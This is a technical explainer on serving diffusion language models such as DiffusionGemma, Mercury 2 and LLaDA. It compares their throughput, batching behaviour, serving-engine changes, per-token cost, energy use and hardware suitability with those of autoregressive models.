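| Short programs (HumanEval) | 23.0 | 1,838 | 1,174 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 17.2 | 1,368 | 1,464 | 1.07 | 0.33 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 16.7 | 1,208 | 5,647 | 4.68 | 0.55 |
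| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 19.3 | 1,365 | 6,445 | 4.72 | 0.98 |
| Harder programs (LiveCodeBench-v6) | 18.5 | 1,278 | 7,534 | 5.89 | 1.39 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 15.1 | 951 | 11,622 | 12.23 | 4.11 |

The model generates tokens half as fast on Codeforces as on GSM8K, for two reasons. It is less certain of its predictions, so it writes fewer tokens per pass. Each pass also takes longer, about 15.9 milliseconds compared with 12.4, because attention reads a KV cache that grows with the answer. A Codeforces request takes 26 times as long as a GSM8K request. The lower speed accounts for a factor of two, and longer answers account for the rest.

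Short replies can be slow in tokens per second and still arrive quickly. Without reasoning, DiffusionGemma's answers on IFEval averaged 239 tokens, less than one full canvas. It generated only 9 tokens per pass, or 732 tokens per second, but the average answer took only about a third of a second.

Answer length also widens the time gap between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. On the seven benchmarks, Gemma 4's answers averaged 7,207 tokens and DiffusionGemma's averaged 4,001. At 303 tokens per second, Gemma 4 with MTP would need about 24 seconds for an average answer, nearly nine times the 2.7 seconds DiffusionGemma would need. DiffusionGemma generates tokens 4.9 times as fast, and Gemma 4's answers are 1.8 times as long. However, Gemma 4's longer answers also score higher.

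The same caution applies to Inception's reply times for Mercury 2. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports Inception's figures for a complete reply as 1.7 seconds for Mercury 2, 14.4 for Gemini 3 Flash and 23.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning switched on. At 1,009 tokens per second, Mercury 2 could write at most about 1,700 tokens in 1.7 seconds. A model that writes more reasoning takes longer at the same speed, so the ratios of 8 and 14 between these times can't be read as ratios of generation speed.

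## What happens when many requests share the chip?

A diffusion model is fast for a single request because it uses arithmetic capacity that autoregressive (AR) decoding leaves idle. On a busy server, AR decoding already uses much of that capacity by batching requests together. Diffusion then has less to gain, and the predictions it discards take up chip time that could be used to generate other users' tokens.

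At any batch size, the speed-up of diffusion over AR decoding is TPF ÷ r, where TPF is the number of tokens per forward pass and r is the time a diffusion pass takes divided by the time an AR pass takes. Larger batches raise r. With one request, a DiffusionGemma pass takes only 2.8 times as long as a Gemma 4 pass, although it computes 256 times as many positions. If arithmetic speed limited both models, r would be close to 256, and DiffusionGemma would be about 13 times slower even at 20 tokens per pass. AR decoding becomes faster once the batch is large enough for r to exceed TPF.

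In *Sangam*, Kedia, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed passes for LLaDA and Dream against Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two AR models with matching designs. As the batch grew, the diffusion passes became several times longer, while the AR passes lengthened only a little, even at 64 requests. Each diffusion request adds a block of 32 positions to the pass, compared with one for an AR request, so a handful of diffusion requests is enough to saturate the chip.

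### Token utilisation

Token utilisation is the share of computed positions that become part of the reply:

token utilisation = committed tokens ÷ computed positions

An AR model's utilisation is 100%, because every position it computes while writing produces a token. Wei and colleagues measured an average of 3.8 committed tokens per pass for SDAR-8B, a diffusion model derived from Qwen3-8B that writes in blocks of 32. Its utilisation is 3.8/32, or about 12%, so it computes more than eight positions for each token it commits. DiffusionGemma commits more tokens per pass, 19.74, but its blocks have 256 positions. It therefore computes about 13 positions per token, a utilisation of 7.7%.

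Utilisation varies widely with the text. SDAR-8B committed 6.1 tokens per pass (19% utilisation) on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, but only 1.9 (6%) on the instructions in IFEval. LLaDA 2.0-16B committed 1.3 tokens per pass on IFEval, so it computed 25 positions for each token it committed.

Discarded positions cost little time while the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Peng and colleagues show why by writing throughput as a ratio:

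tokens per second = operations per second ÷ operations per token

While the chip is memory-bound, computing a block of G positions instead of one raises the operations per second about G-fold, because the chip uses each weight it loads for G positions. The operations per token also rise G-fold if the model settles only one token per pass, so throughput improves only when it settles more than one. Once the chip is compute-bound, the operations per second stop rising and only the operations per token matter. An AR model then has the advantage. If each position takes the same amount of arithmetic, it needs about 1/8 as many operations per token as SDAR-8B and 1/13 as many as DiffusionGemma.

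### Where AR decoding overtakes diffusion

Wei and colleagues measure the load on a chip as batch size times block size. An A100 running an 8-billion-parameter model nears saturation at about 512 positions per pass. Autoregressive decoding reaches that load with 512 requests, while block decoding reaches it with 64 requests at a block size of 8 and 16 requests at a block size of 32.

Diffusion decoding saturates the chip before AR decoding overtakes it. At 16 requests, SDAR-8B commits about 61 tokens per pass (16 × 3.8). If an AR pass takes about as long, AR decoding should catch up at around 61 requests and eventually lead by about eight times. Diffusion did better than this in measurements. Blocks of 32 gave up to 3.2 times the throughput of AR decoding at batches of up to 16, and fell behind only above about 128 requests. AR decoding eventually led by up to 6.2 times. The estimate is probably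 off because saturation sets in gradually and AR passes also lengthen as each request adds its own cache.

Two other experiments put the crossover much earlier:

| | Peng and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | Fast-dLLM v2 7B | SDAR-8B | DiffusionGemma 26B |
| AR model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 26B |
| Chip and precision | A800, 16-bit | A100, 16-bit | H100, 8-bit |
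| Diffusion leads up to | 2 to 4 requests | About 128 requests | About 32 requests |

Peng and colleagues tested batches of 1 to 64 requests on GSM8K problems, with 256-token replies. Fast-dLLM v2 stayed ahead in batches of up to four requests with 40-token prompts, and up to two with 920-token prompts. The original LLaDA, which has no KV cache, gained no throughput from batching. It ran out of memory at 16 requests with the long prompts and at 64 with the short ones.

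The A800 and A100 are nearly the same chip, and the models are about the same size, so software is the most likely reason that Peng's crossover differs from Wei's. Wei and colleagues built on LMDeploy, a serving engine with tuned attention code that can change the batch after every pass. Peng and colleagues used the general-purpose Transformers library. They found that as the batch grew, the version of Fast-dLLM v2 that settles several tokens per pass slowed to the speed of the version that settles one. A likely cause is that each block had to wait for its slowest request, and a larger batch is more likely to include a request that needs nearly the maximum number of passes.

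Google DeepMind kept the 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token replies of its single-request test and raised the number of concurrent requests. At small batches, DiffusionGemma had higher per-user speed and total throughput than Gemma 4, even when Gemma 4 used multi-token prediction (MTP). Autoregressive decoding began to have higher throughput at around 32 concurrent requests.

DiffusionGemma's blocks are eight times as long as SDAR-8B's and its token utilisation is lower, so it should lose its lead sooner, but its design and hardware compensate for much of this. DiffusionGemma uses 3.85 billion weights per position, compared with about 8 billion for SDAR-8B. The H100's peak 8-bit rate is also more than six times the A100's peak 16-bit rate. At these peak rates, the H100 can compute about 13 times as many DiffusionGemma positions per second as the A100 can compute SDAR-8B positions.

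Batching also helps a mixture-of-experts AR model less than it helps a dense one. Requests on different subjects use different experts, so a larger batch loads more weights in each pass. DiffusionGemma already loads about 84 of the 128 experts per layer for a single request.

Long contexts should also favour diffusion, because an AR model reads a request's whole cache for every token it writes, while DiffusionGemma reads it once for about 20 tokens. Peng and colleagues found the opposite, as the crossover came earlier with the longer prompt. But their longest prompt was less than a quarter the length of Google DeepMind's, so reading the cache took up less of each pass.

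The crossover at 32 requests may move, because Google DeepMind had not tuned DiffusionGemma for batches larger than one. At larger batch sizes, the software used poorly suited GPU routines, and at 32 requests sampling had to process more than 2 billion probabilities per pass. Google DeepMind expects a large gain from keeping only the most likely tokens at each position.

### Matching the block to the load

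No single block size is best at every load. Developers can train a separate model for each size, but a server can't easily hold them all in memory or swap between them as traffic changes. Optimus, the serving system that Wei and colleagues built, instead uses one model trained on 32-token blocks and changes how much of the block it computes in each pass. It works as follows:

1. **Skip finished tokens.** When a token commits, the network has only seen a blank in its place, so the software computes the position once more with the real token and stores the resulting keys and values. Later passes within the block reuse them.
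2. **Compute a chunk.** Of the positions that remain, the software sends only the next few through the network. This group is called a chunk, and its size can change from pass to pass.
3. **Slide the chunk forward.** As tokens commit, the chunk takes in new positions from further along the block. If its boundaries were fixed, one difficult token could leave most of the chunk with nothing to do.
4. **Predict the time.** The software estimates the length of a pass with b requests and chunks of size c as

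   T(b, c) ≈ β₁ × b × c + β₀

   It measures the coefficients in advance, separately for the memory-bound range, the compute-bound range and the transition between them. The slope β₁ is small while the chip is memory-bound and becomes steep once it is compute-bound.
5. **Predict the yield.** From the first passes, which use full blocks, the software estimates N(c), the number of tokens that a chunk of size c would commit. It updates the estimate as the reply progresses.
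6. **Choose the size.** The software picks the chunk size that commits the most tokens per unit of time:

   c* = the value of c that maximises N(c) × b ÷ T(b, c)

The following invented example compares two chunk sizes under light and heavy load:

| Requests | Chunk size | Positions per pass | Tokens committed per request | Time per pass | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 32 | 2.6 | 20 ms | 520 |
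| 4 | 32 | 128 | 3.8 | 21 ms | 720 |
| 64 | 8 | 512 | 2.6 | 25 ms | 6,700 |
| 64 | 32 | 2,048 | 3.8 | 80 ms | 3,000 |

With 4 requests, the larger chunk commits more tokens and takes barely longer, so the software chooses a chunk size of 32. With 64 requests, the larger chunk makes the pass take more than three times as long but commits only about 50% more tokens, so the software chooses a chunk size of 8.

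Wei and colleagues tested Optimus at batch sizes from 1 to 256. With SDAR-8B and real chatbot conversations from the ShareGPT dataset, Optimus had 5.6 times the throughput of AR decoding for a single request. At 256 requests, it had 2.15 times the throughput of fixed 32-token blocks, but AR decoding was 9.3% faster than Optimus. Across all their datasets and two model families, Optimus averaged 2.1 times the throughput of AR decoding and 1.3 times that of fixed blocks.

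The masked model falls slightly behind AR decoding at 256 requests because it computes each token at least twice, once to predict it and once to cache it. The smallest useful chunk is therefore 2, and token utilisation can't exceed 50%. A batch of 256 with chunks of 2 has 512 positions, about where the A100 saturates, so AR decoding's lead would probably widen at larger batches.

Accuracy with smaller chunks stayed close to that of full blocks and moved towards the AR model's as the chunks shrank. Under light load, Optimus can also let a chunk of 32 run past the end of its block. This is faster but lowers accuracy slightly more, because the model learned to write each block after seeing the finished blocks before it.

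Optimus raises token utilisation by computing fewer positions, but a server can also raise it by accepting more tokens per pass. *TeDiServe* (Chang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this by lowering the confidence threshold when traffic is heavy or a request is about to miss its deadline. It raises the threshold again when there is time to spare. For LLaDA on GSM8K, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 cut steps by 38% and accuracy by 1.5%. The same hardware could then serve about 1.6 times as many requests. Some users would get slightly worse answers at busy times, which an operator may find harder to justify than a delay.

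DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time. Google DeepMind suggests choosing a mode for each request based on the request's difficulty and how quickly the user needs the reply. An operator could also switch modes during busy periods, though Google DeepMind gives no results for this.

### Requests that finish at different times

In AR decoding, every request in a batch advances by one token per pass, but diffusion requests advance unevenly because one reply may settle each block in a few steps while another needs many. *Denoising Surface* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran requests one at a time on LLaDA 2.0-mini and found that run times could differ by a factor of 11.5 even when the prompts and replies were the same length.

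A server that waits for the whole batch to finish wastes capacity on requests that are already done. *BlockServe* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed batch with one that replaces finished requests at the end of each block. The fixed batch wasted the most capacity on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions with answers averaging about 35 tokens. On average, only 7% of a 16-request batch was still doing useful work. Replacing finished requests raised throughput on an H200 by 1.9 to 10.6 times, with the largest gain on TruthfulQA. Part of that gain came from fitting more requests into memory. The tests processed whole benchmarks offline, so the figures apply to large queues of work rather than to users waiting for replies.

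SGLang, an open-source serving engine, originally updated its batch only after every request had finished its current block, so requests that finished early had to wait for the rest. When Wei and colleagues tested a March 2026 version with a batch of 256, another engine, LMDeploy, was about four times as fast with the same model and block size, largely because it updated its batch after every pass. SGLang's documentation now describes a different default, First-Done-First-Out, in which a request leaves the batch as soon as its own block is complete. Comparisons with the older version therefore overstate how far SGLang now lags.

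A server could shorten the average wait by running quick requests first, but researchers disagree about whether it can predict which requests those are. Amin, Afroz and colleagues (2026), in *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs*, ran LLaDA on 100 GSM8K problems with discrete diffusion forcing (D2F), which starts a block before the last one is finished. Each request took one of 11 step counts, from 178 to 468 at intervals of 29, because new blocks could start only at fixed checkpoints. The step count determined the run time almost perfectly, but none of four simple signals, such as prompt length or the model's confidence after one step, explained more than 15% of the variation in step counts. They concluded that better signals were unlikely to help.

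Zheng and colleagues got a more useful forecast by training a small language model to read the prompt. It predicts how many blocks the reply will need and how many steps each block will take. They then estimate the run time as

cost = α × prompt blocks + β × output blocks + the summed cost of the denoising steps

where α is the cost of processing a prompt block and β the cost of committing a finished one. The server measures these costs on its own hardware, so the predictor works on a new chip without retraining. In online chatbot tests, running the shortest jobs first cut average latency by up to 1.92 times compared with serving requests in order of arrival. The two results are compatible. Chat requests range from a one-line answer to a long essay, and the prompt often gives this away, whereas GSM8K problems are all alike in form.

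### What serving engines had to change

Sharing a pass between requests saves CPU work as well as the loading of weights. In the research code that Amin and colleagues ran on an H200, GPU computation took 24% of a single request's time. The rest went on CPU work, such as launching operations and checking thresholds. Running 16 requests in one shared pass per step gave 16 times the throughput of launching a separate pass for each. No production engine would launch them separately, so the result is best read as a measure of the overhead.

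Engines such as vLLM and SGLang already let requests to AR models share passes, but they were designed for requests that add one token at a time and tokens that attend only backwards. DiffusionGemma fits neither condition, so vLLM's developers adapted the engine's existing code for speculative decoding. The adapted code treats the 256 positions of a canvas as drafted tokens. After each denoising step, it marks all 256 as rejected, so the request keeps its place in the KV cache and the scheduler runs the same canvas again. When the canvas is finished, it marks all 256 as accepted. Speculative decoding always produces at least one new token per pass, so the developers had to allow for passes that produce none.

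A DiffusionGemma batch can also have some requests in encoder mode, processing a prompt or committing a block, while others are denoising in decoder mode. The two modes need different attention, but vLLM previously had one attention setting for the whole batch. Its developers gave each request its own setting and adapted two attention routines to use it. The GPU updates these settings itself, so it doesn't wait for the CPU to check which requests have finished.

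Some of DiffusionGemma's layers let each token attend only to a window of nearby tokens. In an AR model, the window covers the W tokens before the current one. During denoising, it has to cover W tokens on each side, so the developers changed its right-hand edge for requests that are being denoised.

SGLang's developers adapted chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into pieces, to run diffusion models. LMSYS's *Power Up Diffusion LLMs* (2025) explains that processing a block is like processing a piece of a prompt, except that the tokens within a block attend to one another in both directions. A piece usually has 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, enough for one request to keep the chip busy. A 32-token block is too small to do that, so the developers changed the scheduler to process blocks from several requests together. With small batches on eight H20 GPUs, a 100-billion-parameter LLaDA 2.0 model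 reached 500 tokens per second, up to 1.9 times the speed of comparable AR models.

SGLang's support for NVIDIA's Nemotron models in diffusion mode is still incomplete. According to its documentation, the engine turns off chunked prefill and the reuse of cached prompts between requests, and it can't load compressed weights.

Models with attention in both directions over the whole text, such as the original LLaDA, are harder to serve. Each request must return to prefill at the end of every block to refresh its approximate cache, which delays the other requests in the batch. The software can't split these prefills, because every token depends on all the others. Sangam, a system built by Kedia and colleagues, gives each pass a budget of, for example, 1,024 tokens. It schedules denoising first, then adds a waiting prefill only if all of it fits in the remaining budget. Unused budget carries over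 to later passes, so a large prefill eventually runs.

### Tests under realistic traffic

Unlike a test with a fixed batch size, a real service receives requests at irregular intervals. Wei and colleagues simulated this by sending requests at random times, at a set average rate. They found the highest rate at which 90% of requests averaged no more than 50 milliseconds per token (at least 20 tokens per second).

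With SDAR-8B and ShareGPT conversations on an A100, Optimus handled 1.96 times as many requests as autoregressive (AR) decoding and 1.95 times as many as diffusion with fixed 32-token blocks. AR decoding and fixed-block diffusion therefore had almost the same capacity, even though diffusion was much faster for a single request. Averaged over several workloads, Optimus handled 2.1 times as many requests as AR decoding and 1.4 times as many as fixed-block diffusion.

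Optimus used smaller chunks as traffic rose, as intended. At 0.5 requests per second, the median batch held one request and Optimus almost always used chunks of 32 tokens. At 4.9 requests per second, the median batch held 23 requests and the average chunk was 20.8 tokens, with some as small as 6. But much of the gain didn't depend on changing the size during use. Chunks fixed at 8 tokens sustained 5.54 requests per second, slightly more than Optimus's 5.06, while full blocks sustained 2.60. With automatic adjustment, the operator doesn't need to find the best size for each model and workload in advance.

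The speed target of 20 tokens per second also favours diffusion, because it limits how many requests can share a chip. A service that allowed slower replies could run larger batches, where AR decoding does better. Wei and colleagues compared Optimus only with plain AR decoding, without speculative decoding.

Other tests with realistic traffic compare diffusion systems with one another rather than with AR models. On a single H100, Kedia and colleagues served about one ShareGPT request per second with LLaDA, around three times the rate they could sustain without batching. On eight H100s at 7.5 requests per second, a complete reply took 7.1 seconds on average when every GPU handled both prefill and denoising, and 11.8 seconds when separate GPUs handled each. Separating the two stages suits some AR services, but LLaDA's repeated prefills make it hard to choose how to divide the GPUs between them.

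Chang and colleagues replayed a trace of requests from a real service, adjusting the confidence threshold and the number of GPUs per model copy. Compared with existing systems adapted for diffusion, this raised the share of requests that met their deadlines by 30 percentage points and cut latency by 46%. Spreading one copy over several GPUs speeds up each reply but lowers total capacity. In one example with eight GPUs, two copies on four GPUs each took 2 seconds per request and together handled 1 request per second. Eight copies on one GPU each took 3.6 seconds per request and together handled 2.2 requests per second.

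Tests can also understate how much run times will vary between requests. When Amin and colleagues limited replies to 128 tokens, every GSM8K answer was cut short and run times varied by only about 7% around the average. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, nearly all answers finished and run times varied by 36%. A benchmark of short replies is therefore a poor guide to how long some users will wait.

Neither Google DeepMind nor vLLM has published tests of DiffusionGemma under realistic traffic, and vLLM's speed figures cover only one request at a time. Google DeepMind argues that long-context agents should suit the model particularly well, because it reads the cache far less often per token than an AR model does. The 32-request crossover was measured with prompts of equal length and without tuning for large batches, so it doesn't show how large that benefit would be.

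## What does a token cost, and on which hardware?

An operator who rents a chip by the hour pays the same whether it writes a thousand tokens or a million, so the cost of a token depends on total throughput:

cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

If a model needs several chips, the hourly price covers all of them. *SnowballCost* (2026), a study of how long replies affect the cost of serving AR models, uses the same calculation with a price per second. The table applies the formula to single-request speeds on an H100, for each dollar of the chip's hourly price:

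| Model | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 1,456 | $0.19 |
| Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction (MTP) | 303 | $0.92 |
| Gemma 4, plain AR decoding | 204 | $1.36 |

Rental prices vary between providers and over time, but they scale the cost in every row equally. At $3 an hour, the three costs would be $0.57, $2.75 and $4.08. vLLM's lower measurement for DiffusionGemma, 1,008 tokens per second, gives $0.28 per million tokens for each dollar of hourly price, compared with $0.71 for AR decoding with MTP in the same comparison.

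These costs assume that the chip always has exactly one request to work on. If it sits idle half the time, every figure doubles. Finishing a reply sooner saves money only if the operator can stop paying for the chip or has other work waiting, and an AR server could batch that other work. The single-request costs therefore apply only in the narrow case where the work keeps a chip busy but can't be batched, such as an agent whose every step needs the result of the step before.

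### How the order reverses under load

Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, timed 11 AR models on H100 and H200 GPUs. Serving 32 requests at once instead of one lengthened the time between a user's tokens by 9 to 34% on dense models. It multiplied that time by 2.5 to 4.0 on mixture-of-experts models, including Gemma 4 26B, because each extra request brings in more experts. Total throughput therefore rose 24- to 29-fold on the dense models and 8- to 13-fold on the mixture-of-experts models.

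Applying the smaller gain to Gemma 4's 204 tokens per second gives roughly 1,600 to 2,600 tokens per second at 32 requests, or $0.11 to $0.17 per million tokens for each dollar of hourly price. That is below DiffusionGemma's $0.19 for a single request. The estimate is rough because the two sets of tests used different precisions and prompt lengths. DiffusionGemma also gets cheaper with batching, but it has less idle compute to use, and autoregressive decoding overtakes it at around 32 requests.

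That crossover point depends on the model and software. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaDA's throughput on an A100 levelled off at about 8 requests, while Llama 3 8B's kept rising until about 16 and reached a much higher level. LLaDA settled only one token per pass in those tests, so newer models should do better.

When Google launched DiffusionGemma, it warned that for clouds with heavy traffic, parallel decoding offers diminishing returns and "can result in higher serving costs". NVIDIA, which sells the chips, told business customers that the model's speed means lower serving costs, without saying at what load. Both statements can be true, since they may apply to different loads. vLLM's *Google/diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it*, a page of recommended settings, limits the server to four requests at a time and lists a throughput about 1.9 times that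 of autoregressive decoding, which would roughly halve the cost of a token.

Batching makes AR tokens cheaper but slows delivery to each user. At 32 requests, by the estimate above, each Gemma 4 user would receive only 50 to 80 tokens per second. An operator who must deliver 1,000 tokens per second to one user can't reach that speed by batching, so for that service diffusion should be compared with speculative decoding on a lightly loaded chip.

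### What customers pay

Inception charges $0.25 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million output tokens for Mercury 2, according to the price-comparison site modelcompare.dev and LMMarketCap's *Inception Mercury 2 Pricing*. Inception has since released Mercury 2.5 and the much larger Mercury 3, and Mercury 2's price is a poor guide to theirs.

The table compares Mercury 2 with two small AR models and one of the strongest AR models. Maxim, which makes tools for AI developers, listed the small models for their similar prices, so they may differ in quality. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported the strong model's price. An agent step here means reading 12,000 tokens and writing 600.

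| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | 1 million in, 500,000 out | 1,000 agent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 2 (diffusion) | $0.25 | $0.75 | $0.63 | $3.45 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $1.25 | $0.83 | $3.15 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $1.55 | $5.10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $28.00 | $120.00 |

Mercury 2 is the cheapest of the four for writing text, but GPT-5.4 nano is cheaper for the agent. Input makes up 87% of Mercury 2's bill for the agent steps, and diffusion doesn't speed up prompt processing. Discounts for repeated input, which the table leaves out, can also change the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra's input price falls from $8 to $0.40 for cached text.

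A price includes the seller's profit margin, or a loss if the seller is trying to win customers, and the cost of idle chips. It also averages over the batch sizes the service runs. At Inception's reported speed of 1,009 tokens per second, a server handling one request at a time would generate 3.6 million tokens an hour and earn $2.72 from output. If the GPUs cost more than that plus the input revenue, Inception would have to batch requests or lose money, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

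Mercury 2's output tokens cost three times as much as its input tokens, compared with five to eight times for the AR models in the table. Parallel generation could explain the lower ratio by making output cheaper to produce, but a company can set either price as it likes.

The cost of an answer also depends on how many tokens the model writes. On seven benchmarks, Google DeepMind found that Mercury 2 wrote 3,882 tokens per answer at high reasoning effort and 1,222 at medium. At $0.75 per million output tokens, the output for one answer costs about 0.29 cents at high effort and 0.09 cents at medium.

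### Energy per token

Published measurements of energy per token cover many AR models, but there appears to be no direct comparison of a diffusion model with an AR model of similar quality on data-centre GPUs. Power limits allow a rough comparison for a single request. The H100s that Ma and colleagues used draw at most 700 watts, so at 1,456 tokens per second DiffusionGemma would use at most 0.48 joules per token. To match that at 204 tokens per second, Gemma 4 would have to run on 98 watts, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an idle H100 draws about 69 watts. DiffusionGemma therefore almost certainly uses less energy per token when each model serves a single request on its own chip.

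Much of the saving comes from reduced memory traffic. Ma and colleagues cite measurements on a GH200, a chip of the same generation, in which reading one byte from main memory took about 93 picojoules and one 16-bit operation took about 0.5. Reading a byte uses as much energy as nearly 190 operations, so computing extra positions adds little energy as long as it requires no further reads.

Batching saves more energy per token than diffusion does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that going from one request to 64 on an H100 cut energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. For a single request, diffusion can cut it by a factor of at most about seven unless it draws less power than autoregressive decoding, which is unlikely when diffusion keeps more of the chip busy. On a full server, the amount of computation matters more, and DiffusionGemma computes about 13 positions for each token it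 commits.

Speculative decoding also computes tokens that it may discard. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the best drafting method for each model cut energy use by a median of 54% for a single request. As with diffusion, the saving generally shrank as batch size grew, and methods that checked a long block for every request could use more energy than plain decoding. Gemma 4 26B was an exception. Speculative decoding cut its energy use by 39% for one request and 36% for a batch of 64, so a comparison with DiffusionGemma is fairer with Gemma 4's speculative mode on.

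Faster inference methods have greatly reduced the energy that diffusion models use. *CAI-DLLM* (2026) reports that its method used 95% less GPU energy than the original, uncached LLaDA on GSM8K, running on an H200. Another fast method, ES-dLLM, used 94% less. CAI-DLLM drew more power than ES-dLLM (558 watts versus 442) but finished in about 60% of the time, so it used 24% less energy.

Other choices can affect energy use as much as the decoding method does. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 models on busy servers. Turning on reasoning raised energy use about 3.7-fold on average, and using 8-bit weights lowered it by about a quarter with little change in scores. They measured only the accelerators, so their energy figures exclude cooling and the rest of the server.

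### Which chips suit diffusion

A chip suits diffusion if it can do a lot of arithmetic in the time it takes to load the weights. For a dense model with 16-bit weights, each position needs about one operation per byte loaded. The chip's ridge point, the number of operations it can perform per byte of memory traffic, is therefore about the number of positions it can compute each time it loads the weights before arithmetic becomes the limit. Ma and colleagues measured about 316 operations per byte on the H100 and 163 on the H200, which does arithmetic at the same rate but has about twice the memory bandwidth. A 256-token block is below the limit on the H100 but above it on the H200.

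The H200 still runs DiffusionGemma faster because its extra memory bandwidth helps load the many experts that the mixture-of-experts model uses in each pass. But that bandwidth also speeds up AR decoding and leaves less idle arithmetic capacity for diffusion to use. Diffusion's advantage grows when a new chip increases arithmetic throughput more than bandwidth, as the H100 did over the A100.

Parallel generation helps less on chips that keep the weights in on-chip memory, such as the wafer-sized processors made by Cerebras. Suppose a chip had the H100's arithmetic rate and 100 times its memory bandwidth. Its ridge point would be about three operations per byte, so it could compute only about three positions at once before arithmetic became the limit. AR decoding would use a third of the chip's arithmetic capacity for a single request, and a 256-token block would mostly add work.

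**Consumer graphics cards** suit diffusion language models because they usually serve one person and have no other requests to batch. Google says DiffusionGemma fits in 18 gigabytes of memory with its weights compressed, so it can run on an RTX 4090 or 5090. At 16 bits per weight it would need about 50 gigabytes. Google reports more than 700 tokens per second on the 5090 and more than 1,000 on the H100. At those speeds, tokens are cheaper on the 5090 if it costs less than about 70% as much per hour as the H100. In *DiffusionGemma-26B-A4B-it-AWQ-INT4 / vLLM / RTX 4090*, deveraux-parker measured 525 to 575 tokens per second on ordinary prose with 4-bit weights, and less on text that is harder to predict.

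**Small computers with shared memory** gain less. Google warns that Macs with Apple's own chips may not see the same speed-up over Gemma 4, because they have less arithmetic capacity relative to their memory bandwidth. NVIDIA gives a maximum of 150 tokens per second for its DGX Spark desktop machine. The developer Solmaz measured about 264 across four simultaneous requests, or 66 per request.

**Phones** can also gain if the software uses the chip's neural processing unit (NPU). Wang, Sun and Ren (2026), in *Efficient On-Device Diffusion LLM Inference with Mobile NPU*, ran LLaDA with 4-bit weights on three Snapdragon phones. The NPUs in these phones multiply numbers in 32-by-32 tiles and pad any tile that the software doesn't fill. Most of a tile is padding when an AR model processes a single token, whereas a block of 32 tokens fills it.

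On a Snapdragon 8 Elite phone, one denoising step over 32 tokens took 478 milliseconds on the NPU and 4,240 milliseconds on the CPU. A step over 128 tokens took 1,532 milliseconds on the NPU, more than three times as long, because the phone had little spare computing capacity beyond the first tile.

The software therefore had to cut repeated work. Generating 128 tokens took 341 seconds when LLaDA ran on the NPU without optimizations, 87 seconds with a KV cache for finished text, and 16 seconds with all the improvements. Much of the last gain came from generating later tokens from uncertain earlier ones while the CPU kept checking and revising the earlier ones. The finished system was up to 3.9 times as fast as Llama 3 8B, but slower than Llama on the oldest of the three phones. It also drew less power and used less battery energy per reply than LLaDA did on the CPU. Llama drew more power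 on the NPU than off it, and its speedup there was too small to save much energy.

The phone generated about 8 tokens per second, far slower than a graphics card. Li, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models for Mobile Edge Agentic AI*, identify model size and repeated denoising as the remaining obstacles on small devices.

A chip designed for diffusion might do better than any of these. *NPU Design for Diffusion Language Model Inference* (2026) describes DART, a design with dedicated hardware for choosing tokens and refreshing the cache. Nobody has built the chip, but in simulation it was up to 4.9 times as fast as an A6000 GPU and 23 times as energy-efficient, and also beat the H100. DART used 4-bit weights, which may account for part of the gain.

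### What long contexts change

Requests in a batch share each load of the weights, but the hardware must still read each request's KV cache separately. In *SnowballCost*, going from one request to 64 raised vLLM's throughput 42-fold when replies were about 2,000 tokens long, but only 22.5-fold when they were 32,000. Yang and Armour found that tokens late in a long reply took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy.

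DiffusionGemma reads the cache once per pass, so it moves about a twentieth as much cached data per token as an AR model. It saves less time than that, because the hardware still has to do arithmetic on the data for all 256 positions. For a model shaped like Llama 3 8B with 128,000 tokens of context, the cache is 17.2 gigabytes. An AR model reads all of it for each token, so an H100 can write at most about 195 tokens per second, however many requests share the weights. For each dollar of the H100's hourly price, a million tokens therefore cost at least $1.43.

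A diffusion pass over the same cache performs about 4 operations per byte for each position, or roughly 1,000 per byte across the whole block. That is about three times what the H100 can do while it reads a byte, so arithmetic limits the speed. At 20 tokens per pass, diffusion would still handle this part of the work about six times as fast as AR decoding. A smaller block would waste less arithmetic but would probably finalize fewer tokens per pass.

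### The cost of training

Converting an existing model into a diffusion model takes less training than building one from scratch. Google DeepMind used less than a tenth as many tokens to convert Gemma 4 as it had used to train it. The share of compute may differ, because the second stage of conversion also has to generate text with many passes. The model regained the ability to give short answers after moderate training, but coherent reasoning took much longer.

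Further training on a single task can also reduce the computation needed to run the model. On Sudoku puzzles, the released model solved none and used about 41 denoising steps per block. Google DeepMind then fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. This training needs only two A100s. The fine-tuned model solved 84% of the puzzles and used about 11 steps per block, roughly a quarter as many.

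A widely cited study found that training a diffusion model from scratch takes about 16 times as much computation as AR training to predict text equally well. To check that figure, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. Using the older method, they first estimated that diffusion training takes 17.8 times as much.

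Part of the gap came from the scoring. The older method uses an upper bound on the model's error, which amounts to filling in tokens in random order. Real software starts with the tokens the model is most confident about, and scoring the same models in that order lowered the multiple to 12.8.

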